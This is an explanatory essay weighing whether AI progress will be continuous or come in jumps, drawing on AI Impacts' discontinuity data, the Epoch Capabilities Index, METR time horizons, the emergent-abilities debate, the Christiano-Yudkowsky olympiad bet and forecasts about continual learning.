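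For DeepMind, the practical benefit of steady progress is that developers can prepare for the next foreseeable improvement without needing a safety method that would work on an AI of any power. They can also test their methods on each new system and find mistaken assumptions.

DeepMind also assumes that AI development will stay within the current paradigm, in which progress comes from more computation, more data and more efficient algorithms. Byrnes rejects both this assumption and continuity, which rules out the enormous gain he describes from one graphics card and 30 person-years of work. Most of DeepMind's evidence comes from existing methods, so it supports continuity within the current paradigm better than across a change of paradigm. But a change of paradigm need not be sudden. Developers might combine a new method with language models and improve the mixture over several years. Byrnes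 could then be right about the limits of language models but wrong about the jump.

### How OpenAI's view changed

OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. OpenAI says this view called for extra caution, and gives GPT-2 as an example. In 2019 it held back that model, which was weak by later standards, because it was concerned about malicious uses.

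By 2023, OpenAI had changed its view. In a post that year about planning for AGI, it called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". It argued that a gradual transition would give people time to adapt and governments time to regulate, and that releasing weaker systems would leave fewer situations in which society had only "one shot to get it right". The 2025 statement similarly describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

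This explains why OpenAI ties continuity to releasing its products. If the next system will resemble the current one, developers can learn what to fix from the mistakes and misuse that appear when millions of people use the current one. If progress comes in jumps, they learn little from a release about the system that matters, and the release may bring that system closer. OpenAI says that people in the field saw the launch of ChatGPT as a learning opportunity or a setback for safety, depending on which view they held.

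Neither document claims that progress is guaranteed to be continuous. The 2023 post predicts that the last stages of a transition will happen quickly, and says AI projects will probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical points. The 2025 statement says that lessons from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for future training methods. This is a large qualification because Byrnes expects a new training method.

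In the MIRI reply, the author objects that predicting an upheaval doesn't make it safer, just as an accurate hurricane forecast doesn't give a town time to build a sea wall. The author, who writes in a personal capacity, suspects that OpenAI changed its account of progress because its later decisions would have been wrong by its earlier views. The new view is convenient for a company that sells what it releases, but it could still be true.

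The reply's more important argument is about OpenAI's plan to use AI to help solve the alignment problem. An AI capable of that might also be capable of causing a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart the two levels of capability are. Suppose they are five units apart and each new system is ten units more capable than the last. Even if progress followed the trend exactly, the developer might never have a system that could help but could not yet cause a catastrophe. Byrnes has a similar worry about brain-like AI, because he thinks that by the time it could contribute to alignment research, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier.

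Safety methods can also fail suddenly while capability rises smoothly. The reply quotes OpenAI's own 2023 warning that its existing alignment techniques would not work on superintelligence, because they depend on people being able to supervise the AI. Such a method could work on ten systems and fail on the eleventh. Learning from released products still helps, but a method's success with one system is weak evidence that it will work on the next if people can no longer judge what the new system does.

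In September 2026, Pachocki said he expected further "capability jumps", but he described them as the result of a largely continuous process. He attributes progress mainly to increasing computational power, and sees new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling". Based on internal results, he is confident that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. But he calls large training runs experiments, and says their results sometimes surprise OpenAI.

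Pachocki draws a more cautious conclusion from this than OpenAI did in 2025. He writes that developers must scale AI systems only as far as their confidence in safety allows, and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist. This is close to the MIRI objection, since he expects progress to follow its current path but doesn't think developers are ready for where it leads.

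## What the record of progress shows

People who expect jumps and people who expect steady progress both cite the history of technology. AI Impacts studied that history more systematically than most, collecting figures on 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the power of explosives.

### How often older technologies jumped

To find cases of abrupt progress, AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). The researchers then looked for data, which often didn't exist, and never finished looking into about fifty of the suggestions.

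The researchers expressed each jump as the number of years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, which they had to estimate. They assumed that progress had been linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and used their judgement to choose the period over which to average it. They kept using the old rate after a single jump, but usually started a new, faster trend after two in a row. They did not count a discontinuity if a technology stood still for a century and then caught up all at once. They called a jump "robust" if they judged it a clear break from an established trend.

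They found 88 jumps of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends. Of these, 39 were jumps of a century or more, but only 14 of those were robust, and ten events produced all 14.

The researchers were looking for jumps, so these figures can't show how common jumps are in technology generally. AI Impacts calls them a "loose upper bound". Even that bound is hard to apply to AI, because the result depends on whether one counts jumps per year or per data point. Large robust jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.001 per trend per year, but they made up 1.4% of new data points. If a measure of AI gained 13 record-setting data points in 21 months, the chance of such a jump in that time would be about 0.2% at the yearly rate and about 17% at the rate per data point.

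The kind of measure also mattered. Of the 88 jumps, 73 came from 16 trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Six other trends came closer to measuring a product's overall performance, such as the amount of cotton one worker could clean in a day. These had only two jumps in total, neither of a century or more. The ratings of the best chess programs contained no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the boom in deep learning, was not a ten-year jump either, although only two years of earlier results were available for comparison. If general ability in AI is more like overall performance than like a single feature, this is mild evidence for steady progress, though six trends are a small sample.

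One of the large jumps shows how steady improvement can suddenly break a record. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, put the speed of military deliveries across the ocean 351 years ahead of trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but ships held the record until an aeroplane could carry enough fuel to cross. That aeroplane was several times as fast as the ships.

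### A small jump and a steeper line

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the closest thing to a measure of overall AI performance. It combines each model's scores on at least four tests from a pool of more than three dozen. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

In one edition of the index, the record rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 3.3 points a year. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first "reasoning models", which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 135.9, a gain of 5.9 points in less than three months. At the old rate, that gain would have taken about 1.8 years, so the model was about a year and a half ahead of trend.

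That is far below AI Impacts' threshold. To be ten years ahead, o1-preview would have needed a score of about 164. The record didn't reach that level until 2026, between Claude Fable 5 in June (162.5) and GPT-6 Astra in September (167).

Even the estimate of a year and a half is rough. In a later edition, with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI revised the scores slightly and put o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o1-preview, a little higher at 136.6. On those figures the jump was about two years. The old rate is also unusually low because GPT-4 held the top place for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). When Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, the rate before April 2024 came to about 8 points a year, although it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. At that rate, o1-preview was only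 about six months early.

o1-mini's score may not have been surprising. Epoch AI fitted a line to the scores of record-setting models without reasoning training and calculated a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time. In September 2024 the top of that range was about 137.7, and o1-mini fell inside it. The clear break came that December, when the full version of o1 scored 142.7 and the top of the range was about 139.

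The trend after the first step matters more than the step's size. Since September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The record has kept to this steeper slope, and none of the 13 records up to June 2026 is more than about two months' progress above or below the fitted line. That line gives about 165 for early September 2026, so GPT-6 Astra, at 167, was well within the range one would have forecast from models released up to June.

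AI Impacts' history has similar cases. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, the yearly rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 miles an hour to 164, yet no single record was ten years ahead of the overall linear trend. For planning, a lasting change in the rate of progress can matter more than a jump. A one-off gain of 6 points equals about five months of progress at the new rate, whereas an extra 8 points a year adds up to 24 points after three years.

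Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was a step or a gradual acceleration. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four datasets and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. The datasets were the index, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. On all but WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, with a jump between them when reasoning models arrived and the second line two to three times as steep as the first.

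Several curves that bend upwards smoothly fit the data nearly as well, so this is not clear evidence of a jump. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model went on sale. The data show that progress sped up in 2024 but are too sparse to show whether it did so suddenly.

### What a combined score leaves out

The acceleration may also be less general than the index suggests. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers may not have trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI may also have missed an acceleration because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics,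 where training is easier because software can check the answers. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check, such as judging a business strategy.

A combined score can stay on trend while individual abilities improve very unevenly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it scored 69.9% on a programming test, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, released at the start of September. On RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says the gain extended to robot tasks for which it had never explicitly trained the model. An average of the two tests would have risen by about 25 points and hidden the fact that the robot control score had more than doubled. Forecasters interested in a particular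 gap in AI's abilities therefore need scores from tests of that specific ability.

Cost is missing too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The gain is modest, but a business deciding whether to use the model might care more about the price.

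The tests inside an index also change. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models all score too close to full marks for the test to rank them reliably. Some models' training data has also included test questions. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, dropped a well-known test of scientific reasoning because models had saturated it, added two harder tests, and gave more weight to questions that developers can't see. Such changes keep an index useful, but comparing scores from before and after them can show a jump or a stall that never happened.

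### Why single tests leap

Scores on single tests have risen much more abruptly than the index. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, has a similar history. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10%, but by June GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% for that model in September. The 5% and 98% scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in between. Anthropic's rise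 from under 10% to 88% also overstates the field's jump, since GPT-5.5 was already at about 75%.

These leaps are compatible with a straight line on an index. To build its combined mathematics score, Epoch AI assumes that a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty *b* with probability

P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Under this formula, each equal step in ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same amount. Suppose steady progress multiplies the odds by ten every six months. A model that starts with a score of 0.5% would then score about 5%, 33%, 83% and 98% at successive six-month intervals. On a graph, the test looks impossible for half a year and then collapses, although ability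 rose at the same speed throughout.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this pattern surprisingly well. The odds roughly tripled each month in both periods, rising about 86-fold in about four months and then 3.9-fold in six weeks. Progress seems to have sped up sharply when measured in percentage points, because models gained 30 points in the first period and another 32 in the much shorter second one. With three data points from two companies, the steady rate could easily be a coincidence, and the score isn't strictly a probability of success. Still, the figures can be explained without a jump between July and September.

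They can't rule out a jump before March either. AI Impacts didn't look for a discontinuity where it had fewer than two earlier data points, because there was no trend to break. Scores on a test built to defeat current models start near zero, so there is no useful history when the large gains begin. If the trend is a tripling of the odds each month, it is extremely fast, and a developer that checked its models only twice a year would see the score go from negligible to respectable between checks.

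### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about the same problem a few years earlier, when they compared models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models had it but small ones didn't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. They collected dozens of examples, including three-digit addition, where scores were close to zero for small versions of GPT-3 and then climbed steeply for larger ones. If abilities really appear this way, a somewhat larger model could have a dangerous ability that its predecessor showed no sign of.

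Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose an arithmetic test gives credit only if all five digits of an answer are right. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time will score about 8%, rising to 33% at 80% per digit and 77% at 95%. A steady gain in per-digit accuracy therefore looks like a late surge in the test score.

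To test this explanation, they graded the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by how many characters of each answer were wrong, and the improvement with size became smooth. They also asked many more questions and found that small models that had seemed unable to do the sums did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under just two ways of scoring, both all-or-nothing. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly just by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

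Their results show that a sudden rise on a pass-or-fail test is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model, but not that every ability grows smoothly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even with smoother scores. Schaeffer and other colleagues also found in 2024 that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives each wrong answer as well as the right one. So many abilities may have a smooth score, but forecasters have to find it before the ability appears, which is much harder than finding it afterwards.

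The all-or-nothing score can also be the right one for practical purposes. A company can't use payroll software that gets only most of the digits right. If a job has value only when every part is correct, that value reaches customers late and quickly, just as the Atlantic speed record did. The continuous measure is better for predicting when this will happen, but the all-or-nothing score is better for judging how much will change.

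### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon avoids one weakness of percentage scores, which can't rise above 100%. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, give the formula as

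P = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and β is how quickly its success falls off on longer tasks. If β is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is thus a level of difficulty, and it would be a mistake to think that such a model works reliably for an hour.

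The original study used 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up, and Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration to October 2024. METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days since the start of 2024. In March, however, METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. According to Globaia's summary, the horizon rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026. That is about 15 doublings in a little over seven years.

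On a logarithmic scale, these horizons climb fairly steadily and then more steeply at the end, much like the index. They are also the best evidence for continuity on a measure that ordinary readers can interpret. But the last values are close to the limit of what METR can measure. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of the tasks are long enough to show where a very strong model begins to fail.

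This ceiling limits the size of the jumps METR can measure. In early 2025 the best models had a horizon of about one hour, four doublings below 16 hours. At the original rate, four doublings take 28 months, so the largest jump METR could have measured reliably at that time was a little over two years of progress. METR's results would have shown only that a new model with a horizon of several weeks was beyond the test's range, so the absence of a ten-year jump from the chart is not evidence against one.

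Longer tasks are expensive to make because METR has to pay skilled people to do them, so other evidence is now needed as well. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic, and estimated that progress there had about doubled in speed. According to Globaia, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Outsiders can't check the estimate as they could a chart of test results, though it may well be right.

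### One exponential or two S-curves

Ge and colleagues accept METR's data up to November 2025 but dispute that it follows an exponential curve. Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth accelerates up to an inflection point, then slows and levels off. Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

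Later results have fit that single curve poorly. An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection, had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table, so the curve should have leveled off at no more than about seven hours. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The comparison is inexact because METR had changed its set of tasks, but the gap is large.

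Their more interesting proposal has two curves, one for the ability of the underlying model and one for what reasoning training adds. Leaving out constants,

horizon = base × (1 + reasoning).

Each part follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for the reasoning part. In this account, gains from larger models were starting to run out just as reasoning training arrived, which kept total growth looking exponential. The researchers prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows rapidly while new inflection points keep arriving and flattens after the last one. They conclude that exponential growth will end unless someone finds another breakthrough of similar size.

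The statistical support for the two-curve account is modest. Ge and colleagues judge the curves by how well they fit the same 15 models used to draw them, and their version has more adjustable numbers than METR's line. They also measure errors in minutes, so a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a three-hour horizon as for one with a ten-minute horizon. As a result, the latest models largely determine which curve fits better. METR fits the logarithm, which gives early models much more weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and present their account as a plausible alternative, without claiming to have refuted METR.

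METR's chart can't settle the matter either, because the leading models had reached the 16-hour ceiling by spring 2026, and the two forecasts don't diverge until about July. GPT-6 Astra's place on the Epoch index in September shows no sign of a plateau, and the models released in November did better than it on several tests. But a few months is too short to rule out a gentle slowdown.

The two-curve account is valuable even if its forecast is wrong, because it shows that irregular advances can produce a smooth trend. Hanson expected steady growth because thousands of small improvements average out, but Ge and colleagues get nearly the same line from two large improvements that happen to follow each other closely. If AI has progressed this way, the trend is safe to extrapolate only as long as discoveries keep arriving at the same pace. A late discovery would stall progress, and one much larger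 than usual would produce the kind of jump that Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect.

### A bet on the mathematics olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted at least one testable prediction from their disagreement. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best secondary-school students in the world have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Each estimated the probability that, by the 2025 contest, an AI built beforehand would be able to win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded his own estimate as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. Christiano gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem.

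In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, but took up to three days on some problems. A year later an advanced version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the time limit, and the contest's graders awarded it 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental model, graded by three former medallists. Neither system solved the sixth and hardest problem. The results therefore favoured Yudkowsky on the gold medal but supported Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem.

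The result is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If the two probabilities fairly represent the two views of progress, a gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so someone who had thought the views equally plausible should have moved to 67% for Yudkowsky's. Had no AI won gold, the evidence for Christiano's view would have been weaker still, because both men expected that outcome. The same person should then have moved to only about 52% for Christiano's.

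It's also unclear whether the medal shows a jump. Both men thought it unlikely, so the result suggests that progress in mathematics was faster than either expected, but not necessarily that it was sudden. The near miss in 2024 makes the progress look more like a steep climb than a jump. A medal is also pass-or-fail. The threshold for gold in 2025 was 35 points, and if the graders had taken one more point from each system, Christiano would have won.

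## Whether missing abilities are filled one at a time

Some researchers think the most important ability current AI lacks is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after training. A model's weights normally stay the same after training, however many tasks it performs, so it doesn't get better with practice as people do. A model that can win a gold medal in mathematics may still be unable to learn, over six months in a job, how one client likes things done. Continual learning is a good case for comparing steps with jumps, because solving it could make models far more useful even if their scores on existing tests barely changed.

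### An uneven profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure such gaps. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This is a looser standard than doing roughly all the cognitive work people can do, since no single adult can do every job. The paper scores AI out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten broad abilities. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of results on human tests.

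| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Seven of the ten scores rose between the two models, by one to seven points, so these abilities did not arrive one at a time. The other three scores stayed the same. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which the tests check with requests such as recalling an address from earlier in the day or a film from last weekend. Retrieval stayed at four because both models often made things up. The comparison can't show whether reasoning improved gradually or suddenly, since it has only two models,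 released more than two years apart. It also describes AI as of October 2025, and the leading models have improved a great deal since.

The total score can hide the most important gap. A perfect score for long-term memory would add only 10 points to GPT-5's total, although it might transform what the model could do at work. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability, not only the total.

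*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the same observation, that an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs the whole person. It combines the ten ability scores under a range of averaging rules, some of which penalise weak abilities more heavily than others. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is severe because a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-5 scores 57% on an ordinary average and 0% on a geometric one. If its long-term memory score rose from zero to one out of ten, the ordinary average would rise to 58%, but the geometric mean would rise to about 49%. A measure that penalises weak abilities heavily will therefore tend to show jumps where an ordinary average shows steps. Which measure is more informative depends on the job, since someone who translates unrelated letters, for example, has little need to remember earlier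 ones.

Developers also work around missing abilities before they supply them, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". Engineers put an entire codebase into a long context window because the model can't remember it from the day before, and they attach a search tool because the model recalls facts unreliably. Hendrycks and colleagues object that long contexts are expensive to run, can overload the model's attention and can't handle tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They think people who mistake workarounds for real ability will misjudge when AGI will arrive. But a workaround that partly fills a gap leaves less for the eventual solution to add, so the contortions may make progress smoother as well as harder to judge.

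### When the weakest step improves

Simple arithmetic shows how much one gap can matter. Suppose a job has ten steps and fails if any of them fails. A model completes nine of the steps 95% of the time, but completes the tenth, which depends on remembering what a client said last month, only 10% of the time. Its chance of finishing the job is

0.95⁹ × 0.10 ≈ 6%.

If a new method raises the weak step to 95% at once, the chance of success jumps to about 60%. If the weak step instead improves to 30% and then 50% before reaching 95%, the chance of success rises to 19% and then 32% before reaching the same 60%. Whether customers see a jump therefore depends on how quickly the weak step improves.

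The longer continual learning stays unsolved while other abilities improve, the bigger the jump a sudden solution would also produce. If the other nine steps succeeded only 80% of the time, raising the weak step from 10% to 95% would lift the success rate of the whole job from about 1% to 13%. With those nine steps at 95%, the same improvement adds 54 percentage points instead of 11. Until the weak step improves, progress on the others barely shows, since even perfect performance on all nine would leave the whole job's success rate at 10%.

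When a job has two weak steps, fixing only one helps little. If a job needs ten steps, eight that succeed 95% of the time and two that succeed 10% of the time, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. Raising one weak step to 95% lifts this to 6%, and raising the other as well lifts it to 60%. The second repair gets the credit, although the job needed both. Patel describes a similar pattern in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. General understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning each once looked like the last obstacle to AGI, but each time more turned out to be missing. He expects to say the same in 2030, after much progress on continual learning. If he is right, the large jump will come when the last gap closes, and it may be impossible to know beforehand which gap that will be.

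Companies can also give the weak step to a person. If an employee does the tenth step with 95% reliability, the job already succeeds 60% of the time, and better AI would later save her wages without changing the success rate. This spreads the gain over time. Using a person works best when the weak step is separate from the rest, such as a final signature. But a client's preferences can affect every step of the job, so an employee who supplied them might have to supervise all the work.

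### Patel's two forecasts

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that the lack of continual learning was a large part of why big companies were not using language models to transform their work. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips, and he rated the models five out of ten at such tasks. The models could not improve as his human editors had, by noticing small things and finding out what the audience liked.

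Patel compared improving a model by rewriting its instructions to teaching the saxophone in the same way. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play after only reading them. Nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the instructions became. Within a session, models' suggestions did improve after Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Session summaries helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it.

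Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. But he expected a solution to continual learning to bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models", because copies could pool what they learned in every job. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

By December Patel expected progress to be less abrupt. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that in-context learning could be powerful, but developers were still improving it years later. Patel predicted that a lab would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He expected rivals to work out how the first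 version worked, copy it and improve it slightly. He also expected the model to learn less from each additional instance put to work.

His change of mind was smaller than those two forecasts suggest. In the June essay he had already predicted a "broken early version" and plenty of warning, since laboratories have reason to release inventions quickly. In December he mainly added reasons why the first company to make progress would not dominate the market. Advantages that people had expected to compound, such as data from large numbers of users, had done little to reduce competition. This is a good argument against one company gaining a lasting lead, but it is less relevant to whether the whole field will jump, because rivals who copied a breakthrough within weeks would all improve together.

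The December essay also contains an argument for a jump. Human workers differ enormously in how much value they add, and in white-collar work the very best workers add a large share of it. Copies of one model are all about equally able. A model that matches the median worker may therefore add less than people expect, while one that matches the best could have an explosive effect, because a company could put a copy in every job.

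Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the June essay but questioned whether the gap was one of kind. He guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting from very few examples. AI could also do this through reinforcement learning, he wrote, but it judged its own work less reliably and learned less from each example, though both weaknesses were shrinking. He added that something other than this kind of learning limited AI at most useful tasks. In programming, for instance, models fell short of people who had three hours for a task, usually because the models got confused or worked poorly as agents.

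Greenblatt also explained why a complete solution would be so powerful. He estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ calculations, and he expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. A method that learned as efficiently as a person, using the same amount of computation, could fit more than 3,000 lifetimes into one such run. Companies would already have enough computing power for vastly superhuman AI when they found it. Greenblatt thought AI would probably take over AI research before it learned this efficiently. His calculation supports Byrnes's expectation of a jump if someone finds a new algorithm that needs little computation, but it gives no reason to think that a partial improvement to existing methods would have the same effect.

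### Notes in place of new weights

The direct way to make a model learn on the job is to update its weights as it works. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, describes the two usual problems with this. New training may damage old abilities, which is called "catastrophic forgetting", and a day's work provides very little training data. The essay argues that developers can mostly do without these updates if a model has a long context window and writes good notes.

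At the end of each task, the model would write a few short memories, such as "this company prefers German", and a longer record of what it did and learned. The memories stay in the context window of every later instance, and the record stays on disk, where instances can consult it. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and each task needs half of it. If a model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. The next model then inherits the notes and compresses them. The essay calls this rate of note-taking close to a worst case, since most memories could point to a document.

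Products already do a basic version of this. Claude and ChatGPT save memories between conversations, and programmers keep instruction files that each new coding agent reads. According to the essay, the notes work only moderately well because they are hard to write: the model has to work out what it learned from the current job and which parts of that a new instance would need. Some models also bring up old notes where they aren't relevant. The essay proposes scoring a model on how well later instances perform with its notes, mostly on similar tasks and occasionally on very different ones, with a penalty for long notes. The idea was untested when the essay was written.

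Readers of the essay pointed to a related method called a recursive language model. The model treats a long document as data in a programming environment, searches it, and sends parts of it to copies of itself, instead of reading the document directly. One commenter reported that this clearly improved results on long documents. For GPT-5, the commenter said, the typical cost hardly changed, but each run took several times as long.

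By late 2026, the best evidence of progress concerned learning within a task. For example, better context-management software raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. But ARC-AGI-3 uses short games, so it doesn't show whether a system would be better at its job after six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) still listed algorithms that learn efficiently and update their weights during use among the things a future AI system might discover.

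Notes may be enough for many office jobs, where much of what a new employee learns is which documents matter and who wants what. They are less promising for skills that people can't put into words, as Patel's saxophone example was meant to show. *Prosaic Continual Learning* itself distinguishes having the right information from becoming more intelligent, and expects models to become more intelligent only when developers train the next one.

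The gap could close through more frequent training runs of this kind rather than through one breakthrough. A model updated every few months learns from experience with a long delay. If developers update it every week and then every day, the delay shrinks until the result is hard to distinguish from continual learning. In his reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Kokotajlo said that *AI 2027* describes such a transition, from clumsy, frequent retraining to a more elegant method later in the same year. Performance on the weak step in the ten-step job would then rise through many intermediate levels, though possibly within months.

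### Whether AI research closes gaps sooner

Kokotajlo agreed with Patel that continual learning was important but expected it sooner, with even odds by the end of 2028. He thought AI would first automate programming and then the rest of AI research, so an invention that seemed due in 2032 might arrive a few months after research was automated. In December, Patel wrote that he found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. Kokotajlo replied that they would only have to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning were 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, then a few years later AI could compress the remaining 5 to 15 years of work into one to three.

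Kokotajlo's reply to Patel's objection is sound, because an assistant can help develop an ability it lacks, much as a calculator helps people design better computers. But he also has to be right that AI would speed up the work fivefold. If it only doubled the pace, ten years of work would take five instead of two.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when the help would become large enough to sustain itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stay fixed. Full automation of research is not enough for this, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Their condition is roughly

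(return to research) × (productivity gain per index point) × 6.5 > 1,

where the points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The return to research compares progress with effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. It has grown about threefold a year, and research effort has grown at about the same rate, so the return is about 1. The figure of 6.5 comes from the relationship between computing power and scores on the index, and means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Those 4.5 points must make research about twice as productive, which requires each point to raise research productivity by roughly 15%. Otherwise, each doubling will contribute less than the next one needs.

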